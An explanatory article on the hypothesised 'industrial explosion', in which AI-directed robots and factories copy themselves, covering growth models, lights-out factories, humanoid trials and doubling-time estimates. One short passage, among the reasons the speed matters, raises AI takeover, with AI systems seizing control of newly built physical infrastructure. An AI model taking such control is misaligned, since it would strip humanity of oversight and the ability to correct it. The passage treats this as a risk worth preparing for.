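# Automated factories and robots as a feedback loop on the production of chips and goods

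## How AI, robots and factories could form a feedback loop

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once robots and factories could build more robots and factories without human labour. Production today is limited by the number of available workers, and a country cannot add workers the way it adds machines. If machines did all the work, this limit would disappear, and output could keep growing for as long as energy, materials and demand allowed.

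The idea depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. No such system exists yet. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this explosion would follow from AGI almost as a matter of arithmetic, but even he describes current systems as "not close to AGI". The growth estimates are therefore conditional on AGI arriving.

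### Once round the loop

The loop starts with an AI in a data centre controlling machines. It receives camera images and sends commands to motors, much as a human operator does from a control room. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material through mechanical manipulators since the late 1940s and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. The machinery was good enough for skilled work, but each machine needed a human operator.

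Robots controlled by a capable AI can staff mines, smelters, machine shops and building sites. Together, these produce consumer goods, as well as the steel, motors and machine tools needed to build more robots and factories. Some of the new factories are fabs, which make chips on silicon wafers. The chips go into data centres to run more AI, which directs the additional robots.

The loop needs both robots and chips, and robots need chips to control them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the limits of chips without robots with a world where everyone already has 100 PhDs checking every small decision. At that point, one more chip earns less than it costs to make, and the growth of purely cognitive AI fizzles out.

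A single robot probably could not build another robot, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect that a whole array of factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, could reproduce itself. Closure is the share of its own parts and equipment that a production system can make. Suppose a group of factories makes 95% of what it needs and buys the other 5%, such as bearings and chips. Each time the group doubles in size, it needs twice as many bought-in parts, so after five doublings it needs 32 times as many. If the outside suppliers still depend on human workers, the group slows to the suppliers' pace once the spare stock runs out.

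### Why labour has been the brake

Capital means the machines, buildings and infrastructure that an economy uses to produce other things, and here it includes robots and computers. Capital can already make more capital, but people have to run it. A second car plant built beside the first would stand empty unless it drew workers away from other employers. According to Binder, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce today, and why most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

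Economists often write the relation between inputs and output as

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A stands for technology and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Take α as one third. Doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%. Doubling it again costs twice as much and brings another 26%. But if capital and labour both double, output doubles too, a property called constant returns to scale.

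If robots do the work that L represented, labour becomes another kind of capital and the equation simplifies to Y = A · K, so output is proportional to the stock of machines. The growth rate is then s · A − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested in new capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

In an example with invented numbers, each dollar of capital produces 80 cents of output a year and loses 11 cents of value to wear, and the economy reinvests all its output. The growth rate is 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69 per year. At a continuous growth rate g, a quantity doubles in ln 2 / g years, and since ln 2 is about 0.69, this economy doubles every year. After five years, output is 2⁵ = 32 times its starting level. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, its growth rate would fall to 0.29 and it would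 double about every two years and five months, which is still very fast by historical standards.

With technology fixed, the economy grows exponentially at a constant rate. The growth rate rises when machines also get better or cheaper to make.

*The limits to explosive growth*, a critical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the best-known projections back to this simple equation. Output stays proportional to capital only if no other input is fixed, and land, ore, energy or a task that resists automation could limit growth as labour does now. Economists who have studied the question still mostly find the prediction of faster growth robust. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. *Explosive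 growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine counterarguments, concludes that growth faster than any in the historical record is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

### Where the idea comes from

John von Neumann presented a mathematical model of economic growth, in which outputs become inputs for further production, at Princeton in the winter of 1932. It was published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. As Kurz and Salvadori (2004) explain in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, the model starts with a list of production processes, each with a recipe of inputs and outputs. Solving it means finding how intensively to run each process so that the output of every good exceeds the amount used by the largest possible factor. The economy can then run the same processes on a scale larger by that factor, and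 repeat this indefinitely.

For this to work, von Neumann had to assume that labour "can be expanded in unlimited quantities" and that all income beyond the necessities of life is invested. He counted the workers' necessities among the inputs. Kurz and Salvadori show how close this is to the view of the classical economists, who thought that growth itself produces the workforce it needs. That view describes fast expansion poorly when the workers are human, because raising a new worker takes most of two decades. It applies almost literally to robots, which need electricity and spare parts instead of food.

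Von Neumann also worked on machines that copy themselves. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, he wanted them to do useful work as well as reproduce. A machine that contains a full plan of itself seems to need a plan of that plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the instructions twice, a method that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares to biological reproduction. The machine first follows the instructions to build a second machine without instructions, then copies them without interpreting them and places the copy in the new machine. In 1952 he began recasting the scheme as patterns on a grid of cells, apparently because the version with physical parts was hard to treat rigorously (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). His logical design did not address ore, power or cost, which NASA took up much later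 in its study of a self-replicating factory.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model by counting total labour as human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. He gave labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology grows by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. While machines are too expensive to replace people, the modelled economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs are reserved for humans, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

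Rapid growth in Hanson's model has a different source from growth in the Y = A · K economy. His weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and machine workers alone would not produce rapid growth. Growth speeds up because computer prices halve every two years, and once computers do the work of people, that decline applies to more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. With constant computer prices, his formula gives growth of only about 4.3% after the switch, the same as before it. Binder's economy, by contrast, needs no technical progress after AGI, but it does need constant returns. Hanson also cited his earlier extrapolation from economic history, which he said had large uncertainties and which incorrectly projected that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025.

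On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Carl Shulman, who has written on the long-run consequences of AI, described a scenario in which AI systems first guide human workers through phones and headsets, then convert car plants to make robots, and then have the robots build more factories. He was interested in how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set of the same size.

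Shulman distinguished this from the financial return. A robot that replaces a well-paid worker might earn back its price in months, but the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of output. Doubling everything in one year would require building the whole second factory in that year. Shulman thought this could raise capital costs tenfold. He also thought that savings on labour, larger scale and better designs could offset the increase, though this is a judgement about machines that nobody has built.

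Davidson and Hadshar named the process the "industrial explosion" in May 2025, in what they call a rough research note. They divide it into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and, finally, nanotechnology. *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, replaces rules of thumb with input-output tables, which are government data on what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its output. He calculates from these tables that a fully automated economy could double roughly once a year.

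### Why the speed would matter

Davidson and Hadshar give four reasons for caring how fast the loop would turn.

A large supply of AI scientists could speed up mathematics almost immediately, but progress in fields whose experiments need laboratories and test sites might not accelerate until industry could build those facilities faster.

A fast explosion could also give one country a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The ratio stays at four if the follower later grows at the same rate, and widens only if the leader reinvests more or has better technology. The danger therefore comes as much from what the leader does during the gap as from the gap itself.

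Their third reason is the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control from humanity. Many of the scenarios that researchers worry about involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Other things equal, if that infrastructure is built sooner, a takeover could happen sooner, and people would have less time to make the systems that run the infrastructure trustworthy.

Faster industrial growth would also supply AI with more energy and more computing capacity (the total calculation rate of installed AI chips). Industrial growth is therefore part of the forecast for AI progress, in which chip production is one of three feedback loops, alongside software and chip design.

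### Why physical growth would trail AI ability

Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion predicts that it will start after AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement. Cognitive work, and AI research in particular, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. People record cognitive work in documents, meeting notes and screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Virtual tasks also avoid the delays and practical difficulties of working in the physical world.

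Binder is less worried about this gap. He argues that to do every job a person can do remotely, an AI would already need real-time control, spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects behave, and that with those it could operate machinery too. His disagreement with Davidson and Hadshar is smaller than it looks, because he counts from AGI, while they count from when AI can automate AI research, which may come well before it can do every remote job.

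Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why physical growth would also be slower once under way. The first is the pace of the underlying technology. By their figures, the number of calculations an AI chip performs per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robot technology, they suggest a doubling every one to four years. The robot figure is an informed guess, and a one-year doubling would be faster than that of chips, so this argument is suggestive at best.

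Their other reason, which is much harder to dispute, is the time lag in each turn of the loop. When a company finishes training an AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel on chips it already has. But a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would still need years to manufacture millions of them. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

The industrial loop would be slower than the software loop but could go further. 80,000 Hours expects the software loop to peter out fairly quickly as improvements in algorithms become harder to find, while the industrial loop could continue until it reached physical limits. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also think the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.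 Chips are physical goods, so an AI that had used up the easy gains in its own software would have to wait for fabs to make more chips.

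## What factories and robots can do without people today

Some factories already make parts through the night with nobody on the floor. They can do this with fixed automation, in which engineers arrange everything around the machines so that the same part arrives in the same position and a robot repeats the same movement thousands of times. An industrial explosion would also need robots for work that engineers can't standardize in this way, such as repairing a conveyor or wiring a new building.

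### What fixed automation can and cannot do

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves in three or more axes. Most are arms. To set one up, an engineer programs a sequence of positions and designs a gripper for the part and a fixture to hold it in place. The arm then returns to those positions within a fraction of a millimetre. It doesn't need a camera because the part is always in the same place.

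Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but someone had to program every motion in advance, which was very expensive. A car plant that makes the same door for years can recover that cost, but a workshop that makes 20 of an item usually cannot.

Manufacturers also change the product to suit the robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks gives the example of soft shipping bags, which developed together with suction grippers because a suction cup picks up a soft package faster than anything else. Brooks has built robots since the 1970s, and his companies have sold thousands of them. He adds that the most common robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions of it.

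Some jobs are hard to automate this way. When a line switches to a new product, people have to change the fixtures, grippers and programs and then test them. Cables, hoses and fabric bend, so a robot cannot work out where the whole piece is from the position of one end. A dropped part or a jammed screw creates a situation that nobody programmed the machine to handle. Maintenance consists largely of such situations, and the worn part is often hidden behind several others. On a building site, the robot has to move to each task, and the site changes every day.

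A general-purpose robot would use cameras and other sensors to find a part, choose a movement, notice a failure and try again. Many machines have only some of this flexibility. For example, a camera-guided arm can pick jumbled parts out of a bin but cannot do the next job along the line.

### Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. The best-known examples belong to FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots and the controls for machine tools. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes machining plants where robots load and unload the machine tools, which can run unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots also handle the die casting, where molten metal fills a mould, and assemble motor amplifiers from circuit boards to finished units.

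People still help assemble the larger machines. Workers and collaborative robots together assemble spindles for machine tools and heavy parts for injection-moulding and wire-cutting machines. Collaborative robots are safe enough to work beside people without a fence.

A machine tool can work unattended only until it runs out of metal, fills its scrap bin or starts to cut inaccurately. FANUC's *NEWS 2024-Ⅰ* (2024) explains how the company's motor-parts plant at Mibu deals with each of these problems. An automatic warehouse sends metal bars to the lathes according to the production plan and replaces full pallets of metal shavings with empty ones. A mobile robot with a camera delivers material to the milling machines and collects finished parts. In the section that makes flanges, machines wash and measure every part, so cutting errors soon show up. Most of this work is transport and inspection,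 and very little of it takes dexterity.

*Direct input and output system* describes a concept for 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unattended production. The journal article draws on an interview with Tetsuro Mori, who created the material-handling system. FANUC currently claims unattended production only for nights and weekends, and a weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours.

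Shinichi Tanzawa, then head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that the company used more than 4,000 robots in its own factories, and that at one plant robots were assembling new robots. In some plants, he said, only a handful of people worked while everything ran automatically. Most of the staff were engineers, who received an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

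These claims come from FANUC, which sells the equipment, and no independent source has published a count of the hours worked. But FANUC has an incentive to present its plants as running without people, so its description of workers at the assembly stations is probably reliable. Its robot factory is the closest operating example of robots building robots. The loop is still far from closed, because FANUC buys steel, chips and many other components from suppliers that employ people.

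Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, says in a video reported by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives the company's figure for the whole line as 81%, with people still needed for supervision and maintenance. Xiaomi's *2020 Annual Report* gives about 63% for an earlier factory. If the company measured both in the same way, the newer factory is about 18 percentage points more automated.

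*Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that the factory's 11 production lines run around the clock. Workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards. Robots do the soldering, testing and final assembly, and workers then move the finished phones to the packaging equipment.

At Xiaomi's stated full capacity of 10 million phones a year, the factory would finish a phone every 3.15 seconds, and each of its 11 lines would finish one about every 35 seconds. The claim that assembly takes six seconds matches neither number, and six seconds cannot be the time one phone takes to pass through all seven stages of production. Xiaomi also told Duc that it developed and made 96.8% of the plant's hardware in-house, but that figure doesn't measure how much human labour went into building the equipment.

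At Xiaomi's newer appliance factory in Wuhan, the unlit workshops are for die casting and sheet metal, according to RobotDyn's *Xiaomi’s New Factory Operates Smoothly in the Dark*, which relays the company's claims. The pattern is similar at FANUC. Unattended machines are well suited to shaping rigid metal, while people more often do final assembly, supply and repair.

### How many robots work in factories

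Lights-out plants are rare, but industrial robots are common. About 5 million were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China.

The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) puts the world average robot density at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for every 66.

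| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |

China ranks only 19th in robot density, although it installs more robots than the rest of the world combined. The federation calculated China's density with employment data from the country's National Economic Census. Its earlier tables assumed far fewer Chinese factory workers, which gave China a density of 470 and put it third. The drop came from the higher worker count, not from a fall in the number of robots, so comparisons between countries depend heavily on how each one counts its workers.

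Robot density, the number of robots per manufacturing employee, is a poor measure of how much work machines do, because it counts an arm that paints car bodies all night the same as one that stacks boxes for an hour a day. Even in South Korea, manufacturers still employ about nine people for each robot. Dividing the world's robot stock by its average density gives about 330 million manufacturing employees.

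### How robots learn to handle things

A robot cannot fold a towel by following a fixed list of positions, because the towel lies differently each time. Many developers now use vision-language-action models for tasks like this. They start with a neural network trained on images and text from the internet, which can already recognise a towel and connect the word "fold" with pictures of folding. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

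While the robot is working, the network receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. It uses these to calculate motor commands for roughly the next second. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process, so it can respond if the towel slips.

Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. In a description Brooks quotes from his colleague Benjie Holson, the operator moves a second copy of the robot, or uses a headset and hand controllers, and the robot copies the movements. The operator repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and the network learns to produce the commands the person gave in the same situation.

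This method can automate tasks that fixed automation could not, such as folding laundry, but it limits the robot to what its operator can do. According to Holson's account in Brooks, operators get no good feedback about forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and cannot feel what the hand touches. He guesses from videos that the precision is about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but far too coarse for fitting a bearing.

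A robot trained only by imitation can also make a small mistake that puts it in a position no demonstration covered, where its next command is likely to be worse. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which the robot attempts the task and a person takes over when it is about to fail. The robot learns from these corrections how to recover. A separate network estimates how close each situation is to a finished task, which lets the developers label actions as better or worse than expected. They train the model with those labels and then have it produce the kind of actions labelled better.

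*A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), by the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports results from this method. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved failures. The company ran one robot that made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another that folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A third robot assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. Success rates were above 90% on most tasks.

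The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had chosen and trained for. They are still a clear advance on short demonstrations, because a robot that works for 13 hours meets many small problems that an edited video leaves out. But a 90% success rate means one failure in ten attempts, which few factories would accept.

### Humanoids in real workplaces

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person and is meant to work in places, and with tools, built for people. In principle, a factory could put one at a workstation without redesigning the line. Customers bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to federation data in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That is about one for every 86 industrial robots installed that year. The count includes humanoids without legs but excludes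 consumer and military models.

Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of these humanoids did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect AI training data. Carmakers were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) likewise concludes that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

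The American company Figure has given one of the most detailed accounts of a factory trial, in which its Figure 02 robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. In November 2025 Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Each cycle was limited to 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure aimed for the robots to place more than 99% of the parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift.

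At 84 seconds each, 30,000 cars would take 700 hours, so the robots worked over 50% longer than the cycle required. The extra hours may include waiting, testing and slower early work. The robots did a real job on a production line, which is more than most humanoids have done, but the parts were rigid and went to a fixed destination. Conventional arms already do similar work where the parts arrive in a known position.

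Other trials also involve simple handling. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. The deployment had lasted more than a year, so this averages a few hundred containers per working day. Michael Tam of the Chinese maker UBTech told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. In the same month, Elon Musk said that Tesla was not yet using its Optimus humanoid in its factories to any material extent. The makers supplied all these figures and judgements, though the last two do not flatter their own products.

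### Why recovery matters more than a high success rate

Suppose a robot completes each operation with probability p. If the operations are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is pⁿ. A product that needs 100 operations, each 99.9% likely to succeed, is made without a fault only about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The requirement is much stricter when nobody is there to help. The last column of this table assumes that a robot performs one operation every ten seconds for a 60-hour weekend, or 21,600 operations.

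| Success per operation | Chance that 100 operations all succeed | Expected faults in a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 216 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 22 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

If any fault stops the line, a robot with a 99.9% success rate will probably stop it within the first few hours. A 90% chance of running through the whole weekend would require a success rate of about 99.9995%. Fixed automation can approach such rates because engineers have removed almost all variation from the task. A robot that handles cables or fabric cannot rely on such uniform conditions.

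A robot that makes a fault can try again instead of stopping. If the robot fixes a share r of its own faults, the chance that an operation ends in a stop falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With a success rate of 99.9% and a recovery rate of 95%, the weekend's 22 faults lead to about one stop. Raising the recovery rate from zero to 95% prevents as many stops as cutting the fault rate to one-twentieth.

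This is why practice matters so much for learned control. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations has never had to pick up a dropped part. When a robot fails in a way that would stop a fixed machine, its developers can add the failure to the training data. But a robot can recover only if it detects that something has gone wrong. If a connector is only half inserted and no sensor detects it, the product moves on with the fault inside. FANUC addresses this problem for rigid metal by measuring every flange, since a few dimensions are enough to reveal most faults, but a cable behind a panel is harder to check.

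Real faults are also less independent than the formula assumes. One bad batch of screws can cause the same failure hundreds of times, and a robot that retries will keep failing.

Even so, a factory can greatly reduce its workforce before it can run without people. Suppose each robot stops once every eight hours and a technician needs five minutes to restart it. One technician could in theory look after 96 robots, but fewer in practice because some would stop at the same time. FANUC's engineers, who get alarms on their phones, work roughly this way. Removing the last technician is a different problem, because that person handles the faults that the machines can't.

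### Will robots need human touch?

Brooks thinks today's humanoids will not become dexterous through the training their makers have chosen. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people at manual work within decades. Much of his case concerns the training data. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with cameras while they fold shirts and pick up objects, and Figure has announced plans to train robots on videos of people. Video can show where the fingers go, but it does not record how hard they press or when an object begins to slip.

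Brooks accepts that machine learning on large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he argues that engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems usually split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems used networks with a structure suited to pictures. Touch has no comparable tradition of collecting and preparing data.

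The computer scientist Rich Sutton has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that general methods with more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. If he is right, a large enough network could learn to use raw signals from touch sensors without that built-in knowledge. It would still need the sensors and the recordings, so Sutton's argument applies to only part of Brooks's.

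Brooks also doubts the hardware. He writes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that hands modelled on the human hand have shown little general dexterity after decades of research.

Binder replies, in effect, that robots may not need such hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He takes the hooks, like the remote manipulators, as evidence that simple hardware is enough when it is controlled well, and an AI able to do every remote job could provide that control.

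The history of teleoperation only partly supports Binder. People who use prosthetic hooks can feel some of the force through the cable and harness, and the early manipulators for radioactive material passed forces back to the operator's hands through mechanical links, so both groups had crude fingers but did not work by sight alone. Surgical robots are better evidence for Binder, since surgeons used them for many years with almost no force feedback and learned to judge tension from the way tissue moved. But they had excellent magnification and instruments made for the purpose.

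The neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips and asked her to take a match from a box and light it. She could still see well and move her fingers normally, but she took several times as long as before, so touch evidently matters a great deal for speed. She did light the match, which suggests that vision and persistence can partly make up for the loss of touch. A slow robot is less of a problem than a slow worker if it can run all night, but a factory still needs more robots if they are slow.

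Recent robots have done more with two fingers than one would expect from Brooks's account. Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which Denain and Rivière take as a sign that better software can make up for limited hardware. Holson had proposed a set of household challenges for humanoids, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence showed two-fingered robots doing several of his tasks, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The company had trained its model for these tasks, so the result does little to test Brooks's complaint that robot skills do not carry over to new ones.

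Brooks and Binder disagree largely because they are predicting different things. Brooks is writing about current humanoids and training, while Binder assumes an AI that does not yet exist, so both could be right. They still disagree about whether a much more capable AI would be enough, and teleoperation is a fair test of that. If a skilled person who sees only the robot's camera images and controls only its grippers can do a job, the hardware is good enough and the remaining problem is control. If the person cannot do it, a more capable AI might fail too, unless it could control the machine more finely than a person can. According to Holson, people using today's general-purpose equipment can fold towels but struggle with work that needs firm wrists or separate fingers.

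Binder also argues that factories need human dexterity today because people designed them for human workers. A robot does not have to grip a screwdriver if the screwdriver is part of its arm, and engineers could redesign products so that machines can assemble them more easily, as they did with shipping bags. This argument is convincing for new factories that make new products, but it applies much less to existing plants, where the first robots would have to reach behind panels and repair equipment designed for human fingers.

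## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

If robots could do every job in factories, mines and building sites, including the repairs technicians do now, the speed of growth would depend on how long the existing machines, buildings and infrastructure would take to build a second set. Published rough estimates based on statistics for today's industry, all conditional on AGI, mostly lie between six months and a little over two years.

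### Two rough estimates

In an appendix to Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value US factories add each year with the physical capital they use. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year, if all that value took the form of new factories. For US factories in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital.

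Both figures must have been meant in trillions. The US spent $124 billion on manufacturing buildings in 2022 alone, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series in the national accounts. Capital of $5.4 trillion is plausible compared with the $33.7 trillion that the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* series gives for all private non-residential capital that year. The mistake in units does not affect the doubling time, which is 5.4 divided by 2.6, or 2.1 years.

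This division leaves out compounding and wear. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, growth falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years, so the two omissions nearly cancel.

Davidson and Hadshar make several corrections to their estimate of a two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They expect robots to be cheaper than human labour, and they think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh the remaining labour cost. They also suggest that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last correction has by far the largest effect and the least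 evidence behind it, and without it the estimate stays near two years.

Their other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and they assume good AI control would make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would repay that in five months.

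Five months is too short because of the factory costs that Shulman pointed out. If owners now spread those costs over ten years, doubling in two years would make the part of the price that pays for the factory five times as large. Davidson and Hadshar say that a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, which would cover the increase. The correct ratio is 4.8, so the margin is thinner than they thought, though factory costs are only part of the price.

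Construction time is also a problem, because a new factory takes one to two years to build and a five-month doubling time would require new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become small at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise their estimate to one to two years. They then halve it because they assume that human cognitive work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. The result is about a year or less, and they give it less weight than the estimate from factories.

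They tentatively expect the first doublings in the real world to take a few years. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years with human workers, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Counting the suppliers too

Manufacturing cannot double unless the industries that supply it also grow. A second machine shop needs more steel, and making that steel takes more ore, electricity and transport, all of which require more machines. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record these connections between industries. In the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving combined the US tables with von Neumann's growth model.

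The calculation uses three tables of numbers, or matrices, and a list of outputs:

- A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- B gives the equipment and buildings that it must own per dollar of yearly output.
- D gives the part of that capital that wears out each year, again per dollar of output.
- x lists how much each industry produces.

If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, everything left after Ax and Dx becomes new capital. For all industries to grow at the rate g, they need new capital worth gBx each year. The balance is therefore

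(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, so that Ix is simply total output. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs, none of them negative, satisfies this equation. The solution also gives the mix of industries that the economy needs in order to grow that fast.

For example, a hypothetical economy might have two industries, machines and materials. Producing a dollar of machines requires $0.40 of materials and $1.00 of machine capital. Producing a dollar of materials requires $0.20 of materials and $1.50 of machine capital. A tenth of all machine capital wears out each year.

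Suppose an economy makes $100 of machines a year. It needs $50 of materials: $40 for the machines and $10 for making the materials themselves. The machine industry needs $100 of capital and the materials industry needs $75, for a total of $175. Of the $100 of new machines, $17.50 replaces worn-out ones and $82.50 adds to the capital stock. The growth rate is 82.50/175 = 0.47 per year, so the economy doubles in 1.5 years.

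If both industries also use robots worth $0.10 per dollar of output, the capital stock rises from $175 to $190. If the robots wear out as fast as other machines, replacement takes $19, which leaves $81 for growth. g falls only to 0.43 because the robots, which replace the entire workforce, add less than a tenth to the stock of machines that the economy has to copy.

The mix of industries matters more. If the version of this economy without robots made $100 of each good a year, $40 of the materials would go unused. It would need a capital stock of $250 and, after replacement, would have only $75 of machines left for expansion. Its growth rate would be 0.30 instead of 0.47, with the same technology.

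### What a machine worker costs

Binder reasons that a mass-produced humanoid robot needs parts similar to a car's, and his central estimate of its cost is $30,000. He assumes it works all 8,760 hours of the year and values its work at $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year, so it repays its cost in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar calculate a payback time of five months, mainly because their estimate of the robot's cost is over three times as high.

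The $30,000 is a forecast of the cost under mass production. Binder puts the current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, while volumes are low and much of the engineering is custom. His later essay cites the Chinese company Unitree, which sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. That price shows the motors and electronics can be cheap, but not that such a robot could do a mechanic's job. The six weeks also depend on the robot working as fast as a person. At half that speed, the best UBTech reported for its Walker S2, it would take twelve weeks.

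Each machine worker also needs computing power. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about 1 PFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The highest plausible value is 10,000 times the lowest. People work about 2,000 hours a year, and a computer can work all 8,760, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 PFLOP/s of continuous computing.

In Binder's calculation, a server with eight AI chips delivers 30 PFLOP/s and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. At 0.23 PFLOP/s per worker, each server provides 130 workers for about $3,300 each. Binder says the server repays its cost in about a week, but at the $70,000 a year per worker that his model uses, it would take 17 days.

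The 30 PFLOP/s is a peak that real work would not reach. Eight Nvidia H100 chips come near that speed only in low-precision calculations where half the numbers are zeros that the chips can skip. Without this shortcut, the peak is about half as high, and chips often run well below it while they wait for data from memory. Binder doesn't adjust for any of this. If a server sustained 6 PFLOP/s, a fifth of his figure, it would replace 26 workers at a cost of about $16,000 each, which is still less than three months' pay.

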